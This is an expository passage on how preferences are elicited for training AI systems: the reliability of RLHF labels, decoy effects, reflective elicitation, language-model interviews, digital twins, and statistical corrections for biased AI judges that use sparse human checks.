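All these methods assume that a quick label at least roughly reflects what someone wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start from Converse's survey research in the 1960s, which found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

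Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording might have changed the answer. A label can also be an artifact, for example because the annotator misread the task. Only the remaining labels reflect genuine preferences, and some of those preferences are more settled than others.

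One proposed test is to ask equivalent questions and check whether the answers agree. A researcher can repeat an item in a later session, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask several questions about the same underlying value. Someone who scores a trivial item very differently each time probably has no opinion about it, while someone whose answer depends on the wording probably formed it while answering. The test can't detect people who consistently understand a word differently from one another. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may pass.

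Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two existing datasets with 100-point ratings. In PRISM, which contains ratings of AI responses, they found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items. In 20% of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

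Ghafouri and colleagues report that 36% of 673 paired ratings in PluriHarms were inconsistent. This overstates the problem, because more than half of those paired ratings were of requests they considered unequally harmful, where different scores were to be expected. Among the 281 paired ratings of equivalent requests, 29% were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Those rates are still high for a safety dataset, though they come from only three pairs of requests.

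Researchers classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical content in PRISM, finding 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't apply to labels in general, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when one response is clearly better than another, most labels probably reflect stable preferences. They are concerned about labels on contested matters such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

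Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators' inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. It therefore matters more than random inconsistency, which averages out over many annotators. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. But a person who rates everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, so this filter may remove people who use the middle of the scale along with people who have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the reward model.

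They also consider the objection that the annotators weren't paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and the type of content. This reply is stronger for the contested items than for the greetings, which bored annotators could easily have scored without reading. They suggest repeating a small subset of items, since repeating every item would be expensive.

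*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better" and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers left the "slightly better" comparisons out of their model tests.

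It isn't obvious that they should have. With only one repeat, we can't distinguish between two explanations for agreement of about 59%. Ignoring the neutral option on the scale, 17% of the slight preferences could be completely settled and the rest coin tosses (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5 = 0.585), or every participant could lean towards one response and choose it 71% of the time (0.71² + 0.29² = 0.588). Most of these labels are worthless in the first case, but all of them contain some information in the second. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on.

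Recording how long people take to answer might be a cheaper way to tell how firm a judgment is. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a perceptual task with known right answers, in which people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equal and 1.4 seconds when they were furthest apart. Their choices alone revealed almost nothing about how far apart the options were. In one dataset of real preferences, however, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time was a weak signal, possibly because careless annotators also answer quickly and long texts take longer to read. Agreement between annotators was a more reliable guide to the strength of a preference.

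### How other options change a choice

A person's choice can also depend on what else is on offer. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose a trip to London, both with free coffee. The organiser then adds the same London trip without coffee, which nobody has a reason to choose. If the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%, the inferior trip has acted as a decoy.

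The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for decoys. If 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London when those are the only options, fitting the formula gives a gap of ln(70/30) = 0.85 between their scores. If the split is 60% to 40% when the decoy is present, the gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41. The estimated preference for Paris is then about half as strong, although neither trip has changed.

De Peuter and colleagues argue that such reversals can occur even when people have stable preferences, although some researchers have taken them as evidence that people have none. In their model, a person has a stable utility for each trip but can only estimate it roughly. She also compares the options feature by feature, which is easier. London with coffee clearly beats London without it, and winning an easy comparison is some evidence that an option is good, so she raises her estimate of it. A decoy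 could therefore sway a sensible person whose ability to calculate is limited.

If they are right, a system can correct for the context instead of discarding the answer. On data from an experiment in which people chose between three hotels, their model had a prediction error of 536 on a standard measure, compared with 573 for Bradley-Terry. An extended version cut the error by about 4% on a much larger set of choices between rental properties, but an existing, simpler model of context did better on choices between cars. These results support the view that some unstable choices come from stable preferences, but they don't show that the annotator who gave three scores to one greeting had a stable preference.

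Showing annotators only two responses at a time removes the decoys, but the form of the question can still affect their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from the 1970s in which people chose A over B when comparing the two but gave B the higher rating. A developer who switches from comparisons to ratings may therefore get different preferences from the same people.

### Ten minutes, then thirty-five more

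If quick answers are unstable, an obvious remedy is to help people think. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, built a system that turns an open-ended request into a tree of decisions. Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant how to push out a tenant who has no formal lease. The first decision is about what the landlord wants, which might be the lawful procedure, an illegal eviction or a chance to vent. Later ones cover the harm that helping could do and whether the assistant should refuse, explain the difficulty or find another way to help. Each path through the tree ends in a possible reply.

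Five computer science graduate students each picked one contested request. They spent about ten minutes ranking four sample answers, then described the ideal answer and the considerations behind it. They then spent about thirty-five minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and said whether their views had changed.

Two of the five students changed their ideal answer. One had wanted a question about skin-whitening products answered by promptly stating the harm they do. After using the tree, this student preferred to give the historical and commercial background and ask what the user wanted to explore. The other had an ideal answer about religion and homosexuality, and added a neutral overview as a second ideal answer. Two kept their refusals but added a consideration or an offer of help, and the last kept their answer and added three considerations. Confidence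 rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom said that having more clarity made them less confident.

Two of the five students changed their minds, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The study also had no comparison group that spent another thirty-five minutes with the four original answers, so we can't tell how much the tree contributed beyond the extra time and the second round of questions. The considerations students added may be a more useful result than the changes of mind. All five students changed their answer or added considerations they hadn't written down after ranking, and a ranking alone would not have recorded those considerations.

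Reflection may also make a person's judgments easier to predict. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a language model discussed examples of an AI agent's behaviour with 30 participants. It proposed features each person might be relying on and suggested others to consider. A second model then used the conversation to predict how that person would label 50 new scenarios. It was 9% to 12% more accurate than a version that used the person's comments on examples without the reflective discussion.

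But participants gave those labels after the discussion. If the discussion changed their views, the model with access to it would have an advantage even if the discussion revealed nothing more about their original views. Blair and colleagues might not see this as a flaw, because they think people construct preferences in unfamiliar situations and that reflection helps them do it well. Still, the result can't show whether the discussion uncovered a preference or created one.

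### When more thought makes an answer worse

The same doubt applies to the decision trees, because a language model wrote the options. People who think for longer with a machine's help may end up closer to what the machine suggested. In another part of the study by Ye and colleagues, one participant who used a tree to revise a philosophy essay found it helpful overall but worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure that I was subjected to".

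People can also go wrong when they reflect by themselves. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared participants' choices about when to use AI help with their explanations of those choices. The effort a task required best predicted their choices, and urgency had almost no effect. Yet 66% of participants' later reflections mentioned urgency, compared with 20% of the reasons they gave at the time, so their quick explanations were closer to their behaviour on this point. The finding concerns people's reasons rather than their choices, but a system that acted on their later reflections would have prioritised the wrong tasks.

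When a question has a right answer, researchers can check directly whether slower judgments are better, and the results are mixed. Careful answers were somewhat more accurate in the 2018 experiment. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators judged pieces of work whose quality the researchers had deliberately varied. Simple comparisons took a median of 1.92 minutes and identified the better work more reliably than scoring against a detailed checklist, which took 4.73 minutes. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people checking an AI system's suggestions and found that those who spent longer also "corrected" more things that were already right. The extra time may have led them to see errors that weren't there, or they may have taken longer because they were unsure from the start.

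Extra time can change the standard that people apply. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that people stick more closely to a rule's wording when experimenters make them wait before judging whether someone broke it. If an ambulance enters a park where vehicles are banned, a person who answers quickly might say the driver did nothing wrong, while one who waits might say he broke the rule. Earlier research suggests that the delay lets people suppress an immediate moral reaction. A model that treated quick answers as noisy versions of slow ones would mispredict the slow answers in these cases. It is far from clear, though, that an assistant should follow the slow answer.

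Discussion doesn't reliably settle such matters either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examined three large deliberative polls and found that opinions moved closer together on some issues and further apart on others. A shift in either direction could be an improvement if people had learned something relevant, but the direction alone doesn't show whether they had.

One way to choose between a quick answer and a careful one is to see which the person stands by later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people about an AI system's output when they receive it and again after they have seen the consequences, because users revise their judgments in light of what happens. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses a related standard, which is whether a person would still support the whole course of events given what she wants at the end. This catches choices she comes to regret, but the result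 depends on when someone asks, and a system could win her support by changing what she wants. Jack's app might also need years to collect a single label if it had to wait until he knew whether he was glad to have quit.

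## What can a language model learn from a short interview?

Most elicitation methods fix the form of an answer in advance, so a person can only pick a response, turn down a gamble or type a number. A language model can ask questions in ordinary words and follow up on the replies, much as a human interviewer does. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* calls this generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It works as follows:

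1. Software gives the model a description of the task, such as learning which articles a person likes, along with the conversation so far. It instructs the model to write the most informative question it can about something the earlier questions haven't covered.
2. The person replies in her own words, and the software adds the question and the reply to the transcript.
3. When time is up, the software gives the model the transcript and a new case, such as an article's title and description, and asks for the probability that this person would say yes to it.

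Nobody retrains the model, so the transcript holds everything it has learned about her.

An interviewer can ask about preferences that the usual alternatives, writing a prompt or labelling examples, may miss. In a prompt, a user can describe anything she wants, but she has to think of everything herself. If she writes that she likes articles about tennis, she may not notice that this could mean professional matches or advice on her serve. Labelling requires no writing, but a few accepted tennis articles won't show whether she would enjoy a satirical one.

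Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question. In the first, the model invented cases for the person to judge, such as an article about fusion cooking. In the second, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person enjoys reading about health. In the third, it asked open-ended questions, such as what the person's hobbies are and why they enjoy them. A yes-or-no question can settle a whole category with one word. Open-ended questions take more effort to answer but can bring up topics the model would not have raised. Li and colleagues dropped a fourth version, free conversation, because the model repeated itself or followed the latest remark and lost track of the task.

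### Five minutes with GPT-4

The experiment had 388 participants. Each used one method on one task for up to five minutes, with 19 to 31 people in each group. They then judged a set of test cases, and GPT-4 predicted their verdicts. The tasks were choosing which of 16 articles to read, deciding in which of 28 situations it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which of 54 strings of text look like valid email addresses. Some groups answered questions and others wrote a prompt. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles.

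Li and colleagues scored each prediction by the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 gave a 0.8 chance of yes, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers then subtracted GPT-4's score without an interview and averaged the gain over the five minutes, so a method did better if it improved the predictions early.

Like the plain-distance penalty for rain forecasts, this score rewards exaggeration, so interviews could raise it partly by making GPT-4's predictions more extreme. A second measure avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the model gives higher probabilities to the cases a person accepts than to those she rejects. The trends on this measure were similar, but the gains were smaller and noisier, so chance was harder to rule out.

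Open-ended questions did best overall. They beat written prompts in the article and email tasks, and roughly matched them in the task about stealing bread. They also beat labelling in the article task. Other kinds of interview did less well. The 2023 version of *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* reports improvements over written prompts in 7 of 10 comparisons by the main measure, and in 6 of 10 by the score at the end of the session.

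In the email task, the win was over a weak baseline. Written prompts made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all, perhaps because some people wrote rules that they didn't follow when they saw real addresses. Only the invented examples gave a statistically significant improvement over no information.

The advantage of interviewing also shrank during the session. After five minutes, interviews were generally still more accurate, but fewer of the differences were significant. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, so the main benefit of interviewing seems to have been speed.

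Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and often less so, especially when they only had to say yes or no or judge an example. Interviews also help with preferences that people leave out of a prompt without noticing. In the article task, people who had written a prompt rated how well it covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after seeing the test cases. In the bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8.

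A newer model isn't necessarily better at this job than GPT-4, which is now several generations old. When Li and colleagues gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open-ended questions still worked best in the article task but no longer did in the email task. One participant had answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a dot after the @ sign, but later accepted an ordinary .edu address. GPT-4 predicted this correctly, while GPT-4o predicted that she would reject the address. Li and colleagues treat her answer as noise, but she may only have meant that a dot isn't required, which an open-ended question would have let her explain.

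An interviewer's questions can also influence a person's answers. In one transcript about stealing bread, the model asked how the person viewed society's role in creating situations where someone feels compelled to steal, which suggests that society is at least partly to blame. Li and colleagues checked for this influence by comparing the share of people who said yes to each test case after an interview with the share who did so after writing a prompt. They found no shift, which suggests that the interviews had no large effect in one direction. But the check would miss questions that pushed some people towards yes and others towards no, and with about 30 people per group it would probably miss small effects too.

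A poor interviewer can distort the record of a person's views without changing those views. When Li and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, as the interviewer, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction and then faced more than ten questions about it. The participant finally asked to talk about running instead, but Mixtral returned to the earlier theme by asking whether running could build resilience for emergencies.

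### Choosing questions by calculation

GPT-4 chose its questions with no guidance beyond an instruction to be informative. Several later systems calculate how informative each possible question is. They use expected information gain:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ Pr(a) × H(θ | a)

Here θ is the person's taste, and H measures the system's uncertainty about it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The sum runs over the possible answers a to question q. The gain is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer.

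Suppose a system assigns equal probability to a user's favourite kind of film being horror, thrillers, romance or comedy, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Asking "Do you like tense films?" gains 1 bit, because it separates horror and thrillers from romance and comedy. Asking "Is romance your favourite?" gains only 0.81 bits, because the answer is probably no, which leaves three possibilities. But if people misjudge their liking for tension 20% of the time, the first question gains only 0.28 bits, and the question about romance is better.

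Unlike the value of information, information gain counts anything learned about the person, even if it wouldn't change any decision. This suits a system that will make many later choices for her. A system that only has to pick tonight's film may end up asking about a distinction that doesn't affect the choice.

*BED-LLM* (2025) applies this approach to film recommendations. Its questions led to higher-rated recommendations than those of a model simply told to ask good questions. The test used 200 written profiles of film tastes, with a language model playing each user, so it doesn't show how real people would respond. Li and colleagues compared simulated users with real participants and found that both favoured much the same methods for articles and emails, but not for moral views about stealing bread. The film result may well carry over to people, since choosing films resembles choosing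 articles, but a similar result about moral views would deserve less confidence.

Calculation is hard to combine with free conversation because a program has to turn remarks such as "nothing too gloomy after work" into numbers. *GUIDE* (2026) presents a system that keeps many weighted candidate descriptions of the person's preferences and adjusts the weights after every free-text reply. It can also record conditional rules, such as accepting gloomy films only at weekends. With an optional setting, the system also considers the follow-up question that an answer would make possible, as the program in Boutilier's menu example needed to do. To save money, it compares rough outlines of possible questions and has a language model write out only the best one.

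Another option is to train a language model to imitate the calculation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) does this with a small model of 8 billion parameters. In a film task, the average position of the model's recommended film improved from 0.50 to 0.10, on a scale where lower is better. In a word-guessing task, it needed 3.4 attempts instead of 32. Training it to imitate a much larger language model helped less, which suggests that larger models aren't automatically better at asking questions. But the small model's skill did not carry over to a new family of tasks, so a developer might have to repeat the training for each kind of interview.

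### Two hours per person

Five minutes may be enough to learn which articles someone likes, but researchers have collected far more information to predict a person's answers on politics, religion, work and family. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer their life story and their views on social issues, which produced a transcript of about 6,500 words. Participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, along with a personality test, five games for real money and five short experiments.

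The simulations work like the last step of GATE. Software puts a person's interview transcript into a model's prompt and instructs the model to answer as that person would. Park and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and have since rerun the simulations on Claude Opus 5.5, a current model.

Two weeks later, participants repeated everything except the interview, and 79.5% of their survey answers matched their earlier ones. Researchers use this self-consistency as a benchmark and often report a simulation's accuracy as a fraction of it, because it seems unfair to expect a model to predict a person's answers better than her own earlier answers do. For instance, *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that in the original version of the study, simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did.

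The table gives the current results for 150 survey questions. The last two columns are arithmetic on the first.

| What the prediction used | Matches with the person's answers | As a share of self-consistency | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
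| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A method that uses no information about individuals already scores 75% on the popular scale. The interview raised the score to 87%, a real gain but a much smaller one than the 87% figure alone implies. It closed about half of the remaining gap, while demographic facts such as age, race and party closed almost none of it.

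A simulation's accuracy can also exceed a person's self-consistency. Suppose a woman gives one of two possible answers 80% of the time. Her answers on two occasions match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a simulation that always gives her usual answer is right 80% of the time, or 118% of the benchmark. Dividing accuracy by self-consistency raises a simulation's score most on the questions that people answer least reliably.

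A simulation could answer a survey question correctly simply because the interview had already covered it. Park and colleagues compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 that overlapped. Even so, they estimate that the transcripts contain the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and evidence from which to infer it for about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full time probably has no supervisor at work. For the other half, the model presumably has to rely on what similar people tend to say.

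Much of a two-hour interview may be unnecessary. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth provided 7.8 of the 10.1 points that the full interview gained over always predicting the most common answer. A real 24-minute interview might do worse, because random cuts leave a little material on every topic. It might also do better if the interviewer asked the most informative questions. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the facts people give seem to matter more than the way they talk.

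### Accurate for everyone and about no one

Researchers call simulations of particular people "digital twins". The public Twin-2K-500 dataset, made for building them from questionnaires, contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins have an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers when retested.

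Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave the same twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share an article or apply for a job, and had the twins answer the same questions. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also measured correlation across people, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did too.

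| What the twin was based on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive given that random numbers score 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers, which took participants an average of 145 minutes to give, raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic facts alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

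A simulation can score well without using any information about the individual. In an invented example, Ann rates holidays, exercise and tax forms at 7, 5 and 2 out of 7, and Bob rates them at 6, 3 and 1. A simulation that predicts 6, 4 and 1 for everybody has an accuracy of 0.83 for Ann and 0.94 for Bob. It scores well because nearly everyone likes holidays more than tax forms. But it doesn't show that Ann likes exercise more than Bob does, so it can't help anyone decide which of them to offer a gym membership.

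The choice of correlation can hide this failure. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates correlation across people on one question from correlation across questions for one person. In the example, the correlation across questions is close to 1 for both Ann and Bob, although the simulation treats them as the same person. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, who point out that Park and colleagues calculated them within each person. This probably explains why, in the personality test, simulations based on demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with participants' traits, yet their average error was 0.65 points, the same as giving everybody the sample average.

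Peng and colleagues found that the extra answers did help their twins distinguish between people, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. They explain how the correlation can rise without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might predict 3 for both. Full twins might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still off by one point for each.

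When a twin lacks information about a person, it tends to give stereotyped answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.13 from those of the demographic twins, 0.18 from those of the model with no personal information, and 0.25 from those of the actual people. The full twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Accuracy was higher for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

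Some of the errors were in a consistent direction. The twins' answers showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, and less concern that targeted advertising intrudes on privacy, than the answers of the people they represented. A company that consulted twins about such products would underestimate its customers' objections.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests on their own simulations, with more encouraging results. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation on 75% of survey answers and with the actual person on 61%. For simulations given the interview and survey answers, those figures were 64% and 73%. The differences in accuracy by education and income also narrowed, and were no larger than the differences in people's own consistency. The simulations still exaggerated the correlation between attitudes and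 ideology, which averaged 0.26 among real participants, 0.38 in simulations with full information and 0.57 in those with only demographic facts.

A better model may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies, but probably not most of it. Peng and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-4.1, and neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better overall. In the other study, a much smaller open model scored 69.0% on the survey questions when given both the interview and the other survey answers, not far below Claude Opus 5.5's 72.8%.

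The subject of the questions seems to matter more. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes to politics, religion and family from an interview about people's lives and from other answers in the same survey. Peng and colleagues mostly asked about new situations that had little to do with the original questionnaire.

Park and colleagues' money games support this explanation. In these games, players decide how much to share with strangers or whether to cooperate with them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated players' average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants played again, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. The two-hour interview therefore didn't help predict people's choices in these games. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices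 that would earn the most.

An interview records stated preferences and a game reveals preferences through choices, so the two may differ even when a person answers sincerely. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of behaviour, such as everyday computer use that people have agreed to share. Peng and colleagues also found that their twins were too rational, answering factual questions almost perfectly when their human counterparts did not. The twins did show the human bias towards sticking with a default option in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one, so they were probably drawing on published accounts of the original.

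Training on other people's answers improves the results further. Park and colleagues trained an open model on the interviews, survey answers and responses of other participants, and its accuracy on the survey questions rose to 75.2%. The same training with demographic facts alone reached 62.2%. A conventional statistical method with the same kind of training, but no language model or interview, reached 72.6%. This kind of training requires many people to have already answered the same questions the system will be tested on.

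### When a long interview is worth the trouble

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in all. The interview took two hours, while the survey part of the session took a median of 55 minutes. Asking those survey questions directly would have been quicker and more accurate than predicting the answers from an interview. A long interview makes sense if a system will use it to predict answers to many later questions on subjects the interview covered. Park and colleagues give the example that an interview about fashion would not be worth the cost for a task about exercise.

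Twins are even less worthwhile for someone who only wants to know what a group thinks on average. Across 164 outcomes, Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. They calculated that asking around ten randomly chosen people would give a similarly good estimate.

People also give up some privacy in long interviews. Park and colleagues asked about family relationships and experiences of arrest, and because the model can infer unstated facts, a transcript can reveal more than the speaker intended. Short interviews carry some of the same risk. Li and colleagues cite psychological research in which small samples of a person's behaviour predicted a wider range of characteristics.

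To protect participants, Park and colleagues have not released the interviews or the simulations based on them, which makes the results harder to check. Approved researchers can get the survey answers and the simulations' responses, so they can verify the scores but can't rebuild the interview simulations. Independent checks would be especially useful because three of the paper's authors founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before founding it.

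Companies could avoid most of the interview cost, and take no extra time from customers, by building twins from records they already hold. *Synthetic Personalities* suggests using loyalty programmes and repeat customer surveys, and notes that published research has not yet covered twins of this kind. However, Li and colleagues' participants could skip any question that made them uncomfortable, while customers would have no such choice about the shopping records used to build their twins.

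## How many human judgments are needed once AI can judge too?

Developers often want to know which of two answers people in general would prefer. They can show a language model the question and both answers and ask it to pick the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed such AI judges as a cheaper substitute for human ratings on open-ended questions, which a simple program can't check against an answer key. Comparing every pair of systems takes many judgments, since 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. A judge can instead score one answer at a time, which avoids this problem but can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when developers change the judge model.

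AI verdicts now replace human labels in many tasks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists comparing models, supplying rewards for training and filtering synthetic data. One reason is that they cost less. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or 4 cents each. The human comparisons in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cost 10 to 70 cents each, and the annotators produced only 2,000 to 3,000 a week.

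### More AI labels don't remove a shared bias

Some of an AI judge's errors are random. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at a setting that adds randomness to its output. Developers can remove much of this noise by asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. If every verdict had an independent 8% chance of flipping, a majority of three would flip less than 2% of the time.

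Repetition doesn't help with errors that all the verdicts share. Suppose people would approve of 80% of an assistant's answers, but the judge approves of 86% because long answers impress it too easily. If b is the shared bias, σ² the random variance of one label and k the number of labels, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/k

Increasing the number of AI labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical random error from 3.5 percentage points to 0.35, but the estimate is still 6 points too high.

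*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases in AI judges: they favour longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models similar to themselves. A panel of different models helps only if their biases differ. But *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that published studies find errors in the same directions across model families, although its own experiments used just one family.

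Developers can cancel an AI judge's preference for the first answer by showing it each pair in both orders. A preference for longer answers is harder to correct, because people sometimes share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports a test on summaries with human quality scores. Longer summaries tended to score higher, and correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best ones. Only human answers can show whether a judge's preference is a bias or a view that people share. Yet according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

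### Correcting the judge with a few human checks

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a correction that works without anyone knowing what the biases are. It appears in his essay *AI control on the cheap*, which is on Arbital, a site for technical explanations. He wanted to train a system on human approval without consulting a human in every trial. Let A be the score a human would give and R a cheap score, here the AI judge's. The method has two steps:

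1. Give every case the score R.
2. Send a random fraction ε of the cases to a human, and add (A − R)/ε to the score of each.

As one formula, the score for a case is

T = R + (B/ε) × (A − R)

where B is 1 if a human checks the case and 0 if not. Because the selection is random, B doesn't depend on A or R, and its average value is ε. The average of T over the random selection is therefore R + (ε/ε)(A − R) = A. The method is unbiased however bad the judge is.

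Suppose humans check 5% of cases, so ε is 0.05, and the judge approves an answer (R = 1) that a human would reject (A = 0). 19 times in 20, nobody checks the answer and T is 1. Once in 20, a human checks it and T is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. The average is (19 × 1 − 19)/20 = 0, which is the human's score.

The drawback is that individual scores swing widely. For a given case, only B is random, and its variance is ε(1 − ε). The variance of T for that case is therefore ε(1 − ε) × (A − R)²/ε², or ((1 − ε)/ε) × (A − R)². Averaging this over all cases, and adding the variation in human scores from one case to another, gives

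Var(T) = Var(A) + ((1 − ε)/ε) × E[(A − R)²]

Dividing by N gives the variance of the average score over N independent cases.

If humans approve of 80% of answers, Var(A) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Without a judge, checking 5% of N cases gives an estimate with variance 0.16/(0.05N) = 3.2/N. Adding a judge that disagrees with humans 10% of the time makes E[(A − R)²] equal to 0.10 and lowers the variance to (0.16 + 19 × 0.10)/N = 2.06/N. The last column of the table gives the typical error when N is 10,000 and humans check about 500 cases.

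| Labels used | Variance | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans on 5% of cases, no judge | 3.2/N | 1.8 |
| The same, plus a judge that disagrees 16% of the time | 3.2/N | 1.8 |
| The same, plus a judge that disagrees 10% of the time | 2.06/N | 1.4 |
| The same, plus a judge that disagrees 1% of the time | 0.35/N | 0.6 |
| Humans on every case | 0.16/N | 0.4 |

The number of human labels saved depends almost entirely on the judge's error. 500 human checks are as informative as about 780 human labels without a judge if the judge has 10% error, and about 4,600 if it has 1% error.

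A judge that disagrees with humans 16% of the time adds nothing, because giving every answer a score of 0.8 would produce the same average squared error, 0.16. A judge that approved every answer would agree with humans 80% of the time, but using it in this formula would raise the variance to 3.96/N.

Christiano suggests improving on R by training a model to predict A from all available information, then setting ε, the share of cases humans check, to roughly the model's typical error. Humans could then check fewer cases as the model improves. If its typical error is 0.1, they check 10% of cases and the correction adds 0.09 to the variance. If the error falls to 0.01, they check 1% and the correction adds 0.01.

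Rare, serious mistakes are an exception. If the AI judge approves one dangerous answer among 10,000, people checking a random 5% of the answers have a 95% chance of missing it. The formula is still unbiased, but that only means its estimates are right on average over many repetitions, which helps little if the first dangerous answer causes harm.

### Prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have long used similar corrections. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general version for predictions from any machine-learning system, with confidence intervals. To estimate an average from n cases that humans have checked and N that they haven't, the calculation is

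estimate = average of R on the unchecked cases − average of (R − A) on the checked cases

The 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( Var(R − A)/n + Var(R)/N )

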